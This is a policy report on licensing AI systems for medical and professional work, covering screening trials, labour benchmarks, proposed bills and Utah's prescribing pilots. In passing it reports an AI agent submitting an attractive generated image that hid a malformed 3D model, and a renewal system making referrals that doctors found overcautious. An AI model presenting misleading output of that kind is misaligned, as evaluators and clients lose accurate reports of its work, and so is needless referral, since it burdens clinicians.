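| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

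The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. It wasn't shown to be superior on this outcome, because the interval includes 1. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872, which implies only about 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the standard group. Counts this small can vary a lot by chance. The trial showed non-inferiority because the AI-supported group had a lower rate than the standard group. If the rates had been equal, the confidence interval would have reached about 1.35 and the trial would have failed, even with more than 100,000 women.

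Gommers and colleagues also checked for groups in which AI brought less benefit than the average. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, and it held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. For women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see on a mammogram, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives a sensitivity of 71.1% with AI and 60% without. So a comparative trial can protect particular groups of patients if researchers plan to analyze them separately and enroll enough of them for a meaningful comparison.

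At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists working without it. The trial is strong evidence for letting software help distribute and support radiologists' work, but it does not estimate what would happen if the software read mammograms alone, as an autonomous licence would permit.

### Conversations compared with physicians

Tests of conversational systems against doctors are far smaller. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) describes 120 telehealth consultations divided equally among four arms. Primary care physicians conducted the consultations in one arm, the AI co-clinician system in another, and OpenAI's GPT-realtime in a third. The physicians matched or beat AI co-clinician in every domain of a rubric for consultation quality.

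| | Physicians | AI co-clinician |
|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses | 84.2% (76.7–91.7%) | 73.3% (61.7–82.5%) |
| Treatment plan | 90.0% (80.8–96.7%) | 81.7% (71.7–90.0%) |

The paper describes the AI as approaching physician-level performance on both measures. The confidence intervals overlap, but that doesn't establish that the two are equivalent. If the arms are independent, a rough calculation puts the true difference in diagnosis anywhere between 2 points in the AI's favour and 24 points in the physicians', a range too wide for any sensible equivalence margin. With 30 consultations per arm, the test can detect a large gap but can't rule out a small one.

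The largest gaps were in perceived empathy, confirming what the patient knew and had understood, and asking about past illnesses and symptoms elsewhere in the body. Hua and colleagues found that general assistants also tend not to ask about past illnesses. Still, AI co-clinician significantly outperformed GPT-realtime in 13 of 14 domains, all except empathy. A company could truthfully advertise either result, depending on which comparator it named.

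### Comparison on paid work

Outside medicine, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with people on complete pieces of paid work. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer started from and the finished work. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

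An AI agent gets the same brief and files as a human freelancer. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards. They report that evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's.

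The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by the middle of 2026. Anthropic released the model's successor on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) lists Anthropic's published scores.

| Model | Automation rate |
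|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is about one project. The other gaps between models are much larger than those on MedQA, where the leading models score within a point of one another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a commentary on the release, singles out this gain as large and important, but notes that on some other benchmarks the new model barely improved on Opus 5.5 or did worse.

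Each piece of AI work is compared with one finished job by one professional. Freelancers with an average of over 2,300 hours on Upwork supplied the samples, and the researchers kept only work that fulfilled the brief. A second freelancer given the same brief would presumably fall short of the first one's work some of the time, so a typical professional would score below 100%. A score of 41.3% means that the AI would have served the client as well as the professional did on about four projects in ten, not that it is 41.3% as good as a professional.

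This may be useful for a freelance client, who can look at a bad floor plan and reject it. Patients usually can't inspect a diagnosis that way. The index also leaves out projects that require interaction with people, which excludes most of what doctors and therapists do and much of what lawyers do. For licensing, the index is useful as a model of how to run a comparison on whole jobs.

The judges need to be checked as carefully as the candidates. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. When it was used on newer models, it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human evaluators had scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models well, so a developer could use it to track progress, but its scores were too inaccurate for a regulator applying a margin of one or two points. In one submission, GPT-5.5 included an attractive picture of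 a bathroom that came from an image generator, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed, which an evaluator would notice only by opening the 3D file.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. The same model can therefore match a professional on four freelance projects in ten and still fall short of a particular organisation's standard for an employee.

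### The case for a floor and the case for comparison

Defenders of a floor argue that it protects every group of patients, stays fixed, and is open to public inspection. Together, these properties would make it a better basis for a licence than a comparison with whichever doctors happened to take part in a trial.

A floor protects every group only if it applies to each group separately. A single pass mark on a total score, like the bar exam's, could admit a system that is unsafe for pregnant women. The Swedish comparative trial did more to check particular groups of women than a licensing exam with one total score does.

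An advantage of a published standard is its stability. A developer can prepare for it, and a product that met it last year will usually still meet it this year if the product hasn't changed, although exam bodies do move their pass marks. A published standard is also more open, since anyone can look up the pass mark and an applicant who fails can see by how much. A company's comparison with physicians may rest on private data and a favourable choice of physicians. Researchers can largely fix this by registering the comparator and the margin before the trial starts, as the Swedish researchers did, and by publishing the results whatever they are.

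Supporters of comparison with humans reply that exams no longer separate models, and that people die when regulators turn away a system that would improve on present care. The claim about exams is true of multiple-choice tests but much less true of practical ones such as HealthBench Professional, on which leading models still differ clearly. A regulator who accepts that claim could therefore keep the floor and switch to a practical exam. A floor also doesn't have to rank the candidates who clear it, as long as they are safe.

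The premise about lives is stronger. If a system would reduce serious errors from 5% to 4%, delaying it for a year in a service with a million consultations a year would mean 10,000 more serious errors. A cautious official will tend to undercount the patients affected because, unlike the victims of a bad approval, they don't appear in complaints against the regulator. The Cicero Institute makes a version of this argument when it describes shortages and waiting times as existing harms.

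The argument holds only if the system is better than the care those patients would otherwise have had, and if the evidence comes from people like them. A trial in a city hospital meets neither condition for a village without a clinic. Setting the floor too high for human doctors causes the same harm, since a doctor who narrowly fails might also have been better than no doctor. Most people accept that harm with human applicants, perhaps because they expect those who fail to retake the exam. Anyone who would not accept it with AI would need to explain why the two cases differ. One reason might be scale, since a single approved system could serve every village at once.

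### A system that wins on average

Both approaches can go wrong on the same system. Suppose an AI makes an error in 1% of routine cases and 40% of emergencies, while a doctor makes an error in 3% of routine cases and 10% of emergencies. Emergencies are 5% of all cases, so 10,000 patients look like this:

| Cases | AI's errors | Doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 routine | 95 | 285 |
| 500 emergencies | 200 | 50 |
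| All 10,000 | 295 (2.95%) | 335 (3.35%) |

An AI system that outperforms humans on average but is four times worse in emergencies would almost always pass a non-inferiority trial with 5,900 patients per arm and a one-point margin. Each arm would include about 295 emergencies, enough to make the weakness obvious if someone analyzed them separately. But if the weakness were limited to one type of emergency that affects 1 in 1,000 patients, each arm would include about six such cases, too few to distinguish the weakness from chance.

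An overall floor does no better. A pass mark of 95% correct would admit both the AI and the doctor, and the AI would have the higher score. A separate requirement for emergencies would exclude the AI, whether it was a floor (no more than 15% errors) or a comparison (not much worse than the doctor's 10%). For this patient, whether the regulator assesses emergencies separately matters more than whether it uses a floor or a comparison.

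The average also depends on where the system works. The AI and the doctor have equal error rates when emergencies make up 6.25% of cases. In a clinic where they make up 10%, the AI makes errors in 4.9% of cases and the doctor in 3.7%. A comparative certificate earned in a suburban practice with few emergencies would therefore be false in that clinic, even with the same software and equally good doctors.

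Counting all errors alike also favours the AI. If an error in an emergency does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as an error in a routine case, the doctor does less harm overall. Most people would put the ratio higher, because a routine error may mean an unnecessary cream for a rash, while an emergency error may mean a missed heart attack. Weighting errors by harm therefore reverses the result, but patients, doctors and insurers may well disagree about the weights.

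### When doctors start using AI

A standard based on human performance changes when human performance does. Suppose a regulator licenses an AI system if its error rate is at most one percentage point higher than doctors'. A system with a 4.5% error rate passes when doctors' error rate is 5%. If most doctors are using AI within three years and their error rate falls to 3%, the system fails, although it is as safe as before.

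If doctors who use AI come to outperform a licensed AI system, whether the system should lose its licence depends on who can see those doctors. A patient who can choose is better off with such a doctor, and the licence does harm if it leads the patient to use the system instead. But if a patient has no doctor nearby, better care for other people is no reason to take the system away. This is an argument for basing renewal on how the system compares with the care available to the people who use it, even though the standard would then vary from place to place.

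Measuring unaided doctors will also get harder, because AI can change a doctor's habits even with patients who don't use it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment built to detect this. The researchers randomly assigned 117 physicians to a group in which some patients had a medical chatbot and others didn't, and 62 physicians to a group in which no patients had it. Each of the three sets of patients made about 6,000 visits. If the 117 physicians had begun to prescribe differently for everyone, comparing only their own patients with and without the chatbot would miss part of its effect. Researchers can detect that change by also looking at the patients of the 62 unexposed physicians. A licensing trial would need a similar unexposed group for as long as such doctors exist.

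The standard can also drift downwards if each new system only has to be non-inferior to the last approved one. A system that is half a point worse than its predecessor has about a one in three chance of passing a trial with 5,900 cases per arm and a one-point margin. After several rounds, the approved system could be well below the doctors with whom the first system was compared, even though every system passed its trial. The FDA's 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer compares its device with one already on the market, raises the same concern.

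A regulator could stop both kinds of drift by measuring doctors' error rate once, in a stated year, and holding every later system to it. The comparison would then become a floor, with the advantage that everyone knows where the number came from. The regulator would still have to replace test cases as they leaked into training data and check that the new ones were equally hard, probably by giving them to doctors again.

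### Requiring both

The obvious hybrid is to require a minimum standard in each critical area and non-inferiority to humans overall. In the worked case, the AI passes the overall comparison but fails the emergency standard, which allows an error rate of up to 15%, while the doctor meets it. The overall comparison rules out systems that barely meet every minimum and are mediocre at everything, which would leave patients who now see good doctors worse off.

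Testing the floors requires many additional cases. If a system's true error rate in one area is 10%, it takes about 280 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 15%. With that many cases in each of ten critical areas, a system with a 10% error rate in all of them would have only about an 11% chance of passing all ten, if the results were independent. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 570 cases per area, or 5,700 in total, which is comparable to one arm of the overall trial. Simulated patients could supply most of these cases. A regulator would have to limit the list to areas where an error can kill or permanently injure, and resist pressure from every specialty to be included.

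If an AI fails in one area, the regulator could still license it for others, much as scope of practice works for people. In the worked case, the regulator could license the AI for routine cases and require it to refer emergencies to a doctor. This would cut the overall error rate to 1.45%, less than half of what either achieves alone, but it depends on the AI recognising emergencies. If it recognised only 80% of them and every missed one went wrong, the overall rate would be 2.35%, still lower than either achieves alone, but 28% of emergencies would end in an error, against 10% when the doctor sees everyone. The most important minimum standard for a system with a limited scope is therefore the one for missed referrals.

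A hybrid is hardest to apply where there is no doctor to refer patients to. Suppose 80 of every 100 emergencies in a remote district now go wrong for lack of care, and the AI would reduce that to 40. A floor that allows at most 15% to go wrong would still forbid it. A regulator could lower the floor for that district, but residents would then get a system that the regulator considers unsafe for people in the city, and the local government would have one less reason to pay for a clinic. If the permission expired after a few years, someone would at least have to check whether the district still had no alternative.

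## Medical AI licences: proposals, bills and pilots

Since the start of 2025, academics, a think tank, members of Congress and the state of Utah have set out ways for an AI system to get permission to do part of a doctor's work. They disagree about who should hold the permission and what evidence it should require.

| Scheme | Who or what gets permission | Evidence required | Who decides | What happens afterwards |
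|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues' proposal | A generative AI system | AI board exams, then a supervised pilot | Ideally a new federal board | Yearly retest, complaints, possible revocation |
| Office of Clinical AI Oversight | An AI system in a particular setting | Median human score on the USMLE, then supervised work | A new federal office | Renewal every one or two years |
| AI Clinical Services Act | A company | Usually two provisional years, with performance that matches human benchmarks | The director of the state licensing agency | Yearly performance reports |
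| Healthy Technology Act | An AI system, as a prescriber | FDA authorisation | The FDA and the state | The FDA's rules for devices |
| Utah's pilots | A company, for one product | Agreement with reviewing doctors | Two state agencies | Monthly reports, and expiry after a year unless extended |

### Exams and a residency for software

Bressman and colleagues published their proposal in JAMA Internal Medicine in November 2025. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they compare current worries about AI, such as invented facts and performance that drifts, with late 19th-century worries about quack remedies and badly trained doctors. Licensing dealt with the earlier worries, and they think it could do the same for AI.

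A developer would first have its system take "AI national board examinations" in a set of predefined competencies. The system would then enter a "residency", a supervised pilot in health systems that a national body had accredited for the purpose. If the system succeeded, its licence would list the functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital's AI committee would choose which of those functions to allow on site, much as hospitals already decide which procedures a licensed surgeon may perform there. The committee would also switch the system off if local results fell below a threshold.

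Every year the developer would rerun an updated set of tests and report clinical results. Digital boards would receive complaints and could put a system on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke its licence. They would also keep a public database of disciplined models. Bressman and colleagues would like a new federal board to oversee all this. They also suggest that the FDA could keep assessing systems before release, so that developers don't have to apply to 50 states, and that state medical boards could handle discipline.

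Few doctors face a test every year, but even annual exams may be too infrequent for software, because a developer can change a product overnight. A licensed product could behave quite differently for months before its next exam, unless the licence also required a retest after each significant change.

The proposal's table of requirements gives no pass mark for the AI exams. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel suggested one in JAMA in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gives the example of an AI system that provides primary care in a rural clinic with few or no doctors left. It would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three Steps of the USMLE and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed the cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for a defined scope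 in that setting. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.

A median is a comparative standard, although Bergman calls the result a federal competency floor. Half of human candidates score below it, and most of them still become doctors. The standard would also rise or fall with each year's candidates. It would probably exclude few of the leading models, which answer about 95% of public USMLE-style questions correctly, so the supervised period would have to provide most of the protection. Since 2022 the USMLE has reported Step 1 only as pass or fail, so the programme would have to calculate a median from scores it no longer reports.

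Under this plan, Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the US health department. Developers' fees would fund the office, and its certification would bind the states. States could still make rules on supervision, scope of practice and insurance coverage, but Bergman would discourage them from judging clinical competence. Hospitals would have to check each system on their own patients. Bergman cites a sepsis-prediction model sold by the records company Epic as a reason not to rely on a vendor's favourable reports.

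Bergman wants a route to autonomy for medical AI because the number of doctors limits how much capacity AI can add if it only assists them. By Bergman's account, the US is short of tens of thousands of physicians, and only systems that handle some care by themselves could close that gap. The shortage isn't evidence that any system is ready to do so.

### The Cicero Institute's model bill

The Cicero Institute, a think tank that writes model laws for US states, would leave licensing to the states. Version 2.0 of its AI Clinical Services Act, published on 17 August 2026, would license companies as "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Providers", a new class of healthcare provider. The bill treats their work as a professional service, which states regulate, rather than as a commercial device, which the FDA would regulate.

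Whether a company needs a licence depends on how independently its system acts and how serious the patient's condition is. L0 to L3 are the bill's levels of autonomy.

| Patient's condition | System gives information | System gives advice | System acts under supervision | System acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | Exempt (L0) | Exempt (L0) | Exempt, or L2 if it orders drugs, tests or devices | L3 |
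| Chronic or non-critical | Exempt (L0) | Exempt (L0) | L2 | L3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | Exempt (L0) | L1 | L2 | L3 |

An L2 or L3 system could prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances. A company with an exempt system could still apply for an L0 licence, for example to bill for the service.

The exemption for advice is broad enough that a chatbot would need no licence to suggest diagnoses and treatments directly to someone with a non-critical condition, which covers many of the medical conversations people already have with chatbots. The bill classifies a condition by how the patient presents and what information is reasonably available at the time, whatever the problem turns out to be. The patient in Hua and colleagues' test who reported vomiting, but not diabetes or a skipped insulin injection, would seem non-critical until someone asked about them.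 A regulator would have to decide whether information is "reasonably available" if one more question would have revealed it.

New licensees hold a provisional licence for at least two years, unless the director of the state licensing agency shortens this for a company that has clearly met the benchmarks. During that time the director can restrict the company to certain counties, conditions or numbers of patients, and can require doctors to review its first cases. Despite any limits on place or numbers, the company may treat anyone in the state who belongs to one of six groups, with the patient's consent and a physician's referral or attestation. The groups include people in federally designated shortage areas and people who can't see a suitable clinician soon enough, which could be a large share of the population in a mostly rural state.

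To get a full licence, the company must show that its system's performance "meets or exceeds human benchmarks". The director sets the benchmarks, and the bill ties them to what a reasonably prudent provider in the same or a similar specialty would achieve. That wording resembles the test courts use in malpractice cases, which describes the minimum a patient may expect rather than the profession's average. The bill may therefore require only minimum competence, even though the benchmarks sound like a comparison with typical providers. It doesn't specify an error rate, a margin or a number of cases, so two states could pass the same text and license very different systems.

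The director has 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if an ethics board has to review the company's data collection. If the director misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence once one of its officials swears that it meets the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. This licence lasts 90 days or until the director decides, whichever comes first. The Cicero Institute wants to stop agencies from blocking applications by not acting on them. But a small agency is most likely to miss deadlines when many companies apply at once, and systems would then start treating patients based only on their makers' sworn statements.

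The bill also makes rules harder to tighten than to loosen. A governor would appoint a nine-member advisory board of four licensed health practitioners, one member of the public, and four experts in fields such as AI, ethics or health administration. A new rule that materially restricts what licensees may do needs six votes and written findings that substantial evidence supports it, but a rule that relaxes the standard doesn't need six votes. Any four members can therefore block a restriction, and the practitioners and the public member together are one vote short of passing one. The requirement also covers benchmarks, so raising the first pass mark if it proved too low could take six votes. By contrast, the committee that runs the USMLE raised the Step 2 CK pass mark in 2025 after an ordinary review.

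Licensed companies would report their performance every year, and the director could suspend a licence if the results got worse. Companies would also keep a copy of each version of their system's clinical logic for two years, so that an auditor could replay a patient's case. They wouldn't have to keep components they can't access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model. If a chatbot is built on such a model, an auditor might have the company's instructions but not the model that produced the advice.

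Only the director could discipline these companies, and no other licensing board could restrict the use of a licensed AI service. Version 2.0 gives the medical board no role in verifying a company's safety data before the company gets full access, although a web summary by the Cicero Institute suggests otherwise.

### Copies in other legislatures

The bill has been through several versions. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* already included the new class of provider in January 2026. By June, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses that circulates model laws, had posted a closely matching draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. A member submitted the draft, which becomes ALEC policy only if a task force votes for it and the legislators on ALEC's board approve it.

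An Iowa House bill defines the licence holder in nearly the same words as the Cicero bill, but defines advice more narrowly. Under Iowa's bill, a system is advisory only if the user is expected to "review, contextualize, and determine whether and how to act" on each suggestion. Under version 2.0 of the Cicero bill, the user need only be expected to determine how to proceed. Iowa's wording would make it harder for a company to claim an exemption for a chatbot whose users just do what it recommends.

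A state that adopted the Cicero text would have to recognise another state's unrestricted licence unless that state's rules protected patients materially less, the company was in trouble there, or the company wanted a wider scope than it had there. If several states had similar laws, companies would have a good reason to apply first to the one with the easiest benchmarks.

### Permission to prescribe or to perform a function

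The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, the bill in Congress that Bressman and colleagues discuss, covers only prescribing. An AI system would count as a practitioner who may prescribe a drug if a state had authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill itself requires no exam or residency, so an AI system would only have to meet the requirements of the FDA and the state. As of June 2026 the FDA had authorised no generative AI device, so a chatbot could not have used this route even if Congress had passed the bill and a state had authorised the chatbot to prescribe.

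The American Medical Association's framework of October 2026 would authorise an AI system to perform a function without licensing it to practise medicine, so someone else would still have to hold that licence. For a narrow product, this may differ little in practice from Bressman and colleagues' licence, since both would state what the system may do. It differs more from the Cicero bill, under which a licensed company would have its own patients, order their drugs and answer to an official outside the medical board.

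Existing law also applies to chatbots that claim credentials they don't have. Pennsylvania has sued over a chatbot that the state says posed as a licensed doctor. A state can forbid such claims without deciding whether an AI system could ever earn a licence.

### Utah's renewal pilot

Patients in Utah are already using a system of this kind under a temporary exemption from state rules. The legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and the agency that enforces a rule can together waive it for one company while the company tests one product. This arrangement is called a regulatory sandbox.

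Utah's first clinical agreement was with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions. The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has signatures from October 2025. It lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle. The system checks an electronic network for a more recent prescription, then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests, and whether the drug is working. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start or change a treatment, or to renew a controlled substance.

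Doctronic supported its application with a study, co-written by its chief executive, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. The study was weak evidence for the work Utah was about to permit, because diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug. Most of the relevant evidence would have to come from the pilot.

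The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly and doctors review all of them afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must measure how often doctors agree with the system, among other things, but the agreement sets no minimum rate.

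The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it does not license AI companies to practise a profession. It adds that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription, and that the licensing standards for such physicians are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement, in which the state's licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The agreement also works much like a temporary licence for Doctronic, because it permits work that state law would otherwise forbid and the office can end it at any time.

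For roughly its first seven months, the pilot tested recommendations to doctors, not autonomous prescribing. Accounts of the system's independence conflict, mostly because they describe different phases. The pilot went live in December 2025, according to Deseret News (2026). On 6 January, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the system "autonomous AI". A law firm's newsletter that month, Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, said it could renew prescriptions with no clinician involved in real time. Both descriptions fit the later phases. In April the state confirmed that the pilot was still in phase one, and in mid-July The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill, though Doctronic expected to automate fully soon.

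### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had begun. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and adjust the dose if necessary. Without this review, they said, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

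The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the AI office and the licensing division replied that a doctor was approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said later phases would begin only if the system proved safe in the earlier ones. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and complained that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting.

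The board and Doctronic disagree about how doctors ordinarily handle refills. The board described a refill as a fresh clinical assessment, in which case automating it could remove a valuable check. Doctronic had written in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a system that asks every patient about side effects may be more thorough than the doctors it would replace. A survey of how Utah's doctors handle refills could have tested both claims before the pilot began.

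In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, sided with the board and urged it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The Inquirer reported that the five-member body overseeing the pilot consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors. The state has since involved the licensing board, and by October the board had a working group that met regularly with the AI office and commented on new proposals.

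### What the reviewing doctors found

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a first assessment, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its system and the doctors above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found potential vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had postponed most measures of benefit until later phases.

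The state later released figures on agreement, which ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports as percentages. Applied to 100 requests, they come to roughly this:

| AI's decision | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a doctor | Thought this overcautious | 9 |

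The six renewals that doctors wanted to hold back matter most for phase two, when the pharmacy would have received them before any doctor reviewed them. Some may have been harmless, since a doctor can reasonably ask for a laboratory result that turns out to be normal. The nine overcautious referrals take up doctors' time but protect patients, and the office said it was in no hurry to reduce them.

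The doctors based their views on the information that the AI had gathered. They could spot a missing laboratory result, but they could not know about a symptom that the patient would have mentioned to a different interviewer. This is a serious gap in the test because language models have tended to do much worse at taking a history than at written cases. The state could close it by having doctors interview a random sample of the patients without seeing the AI's notes.

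*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the State of Utah prepared for the licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That makes Doctronic's 91% agreement rate on renewals look better, but it also raises a question about the required agreement rates in another Utah pilot. Legion Health's system, which renews psychiatric drugs, must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's system would fail at 91%, and so would a human doctor if doctors reviewing Legion's cases agreed with one another only about 91% of the time. The requirements make sense only if Legion's cases are much more clear-cut or if reviewers count only serious disagreements.

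Legion's two stages work well together as a filter. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% has about a one in eight chance of passing the first stage, which allows at most four disagreements, and would almost certainly fail the second, which allows at most nine. However, it could send about 30 disputed renewals to pharmacies before failing, because doctors review second-stage renewals only after they are sent.

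Utah has tightened Doctronic's agreement since the launch. Under the original terms, the whole system would have become eligible for phase two after 250 cases, so a good record on cholesterol pills could have helped to release heart drugs from advance review. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office must still approve the move to phase two. The office also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. Separate counts protect patients better than one total, but 250 prescriptions without serious harm would still be consistent with a true rate of serious harm of about 1.2%.

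The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the office. The state had already begun to consider what might replace such agreements. In its slides, it mentions about 40 new pilot proposals and lists four long-term models for the board to evaluate. One is a physician-style licence close to the one Bressman and colleagues proposed. It would involve training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" under state monitoring and continuing enforcement by the licensing division.

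### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah extended AI prescribing beyond renewals. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported on 5 October that the state had approved an app from Nolla Health that can write a patient's first prescription for acne, at prices from $4.99 a month. The app may prescribe only topical treatments, and it must turn away or refer minors, people with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. It uses facial photographs and structured answers, and chooses only from preapproved treatments. In that respect it is closer to the narrow devices the FDA is used to than to a general chatbot.

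Published accounts of how doctors supervise the Utah pilot differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage of 100 patients, in which a doctor approves each prescription in advance. In the second stage, the app prescribes for 500 patients by itself, and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. In the third, doctors check a sample every week. The AI office's answers on such pilots describe two doctors independently approving each prescription at first, then weekly reviews, then monthly samples of at least 10%. To leave the first stage, a system needs at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the rules that exclude unsuitable patients, across hundreds of cases. A stage of 100 patients seems too small to provide that many cases.

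Nolla Health says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's treatment recommendations. That would exceed the 95% threshold, but agreement about which cream to use is poor evidence that the system applies the hard stops, the rules for excluding patients, correctly. If five of the first 100 patients should be excluded, the first stage tests those rules only five times. A system that misses one in five such patients on average would still have about a one in three chance of catching all five.

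Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the acne app is a medical device that needed FDA review before the pilot started, and whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe at all. The AI office says its agreements do not affect the FDA's authority. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA had signalled by July that it did not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot. The agency has more reason to intervene with the acne app. In a renewal, a clinician has already chosen the drug, but after the acne app's first stage, treatment can begin without a clinician seeing the patient's case.

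## Law, psychotherapy and driving

Utah's pilot programs give an AI system temporary permission to do part of a doctor's work. Many US rules reserve legal work and psychotherapy for licensed humans, however well a machine might do them. Regulators of driverless cars have gone further than Utah by letting companies run taxis with no human driver, and researchers can compare those taxis' crashes with human drivers' crashes.

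### Legal advice from a chatbot

Every US state forbids practising law without a licence. The definitions vary, but practice usually includes representing someone else in court and advising someone on how the law applies to their own case. Anyone may explain the law in general, for example by publishing a web page on how long tenants usually have to respond to an eviction lawsuit. Someone who reads one tenant's court papers, recommends a defence and drafts the reply is probably practising law. The tenant may write the same reply without a licence, because people may represent themselves.

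Chatbots easily move from giving general information to giving professional advice. CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, published by an association of professional regulators, summarises the argument that the two become harder to separate as AI systems evaluate a person's circumstances and recommend what to do. A user may first ask a general question about settlements, and by the fifth question the chatbot may be drafting a motion.

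The quality of legal advice doesn't determine whether it was unauthorised. An unlicensed adviser may have broken the rule against unauthorised practice even if the advice was correct. A lawyer who gets the law wrong may be negligent, but still had permission to advise. For the same reason, passing the bar exam doesn't authorise a model to practise law. A graduate who passes also can't practise until a court admits them, normally after checking their education and character, and the court can later take the licence away.

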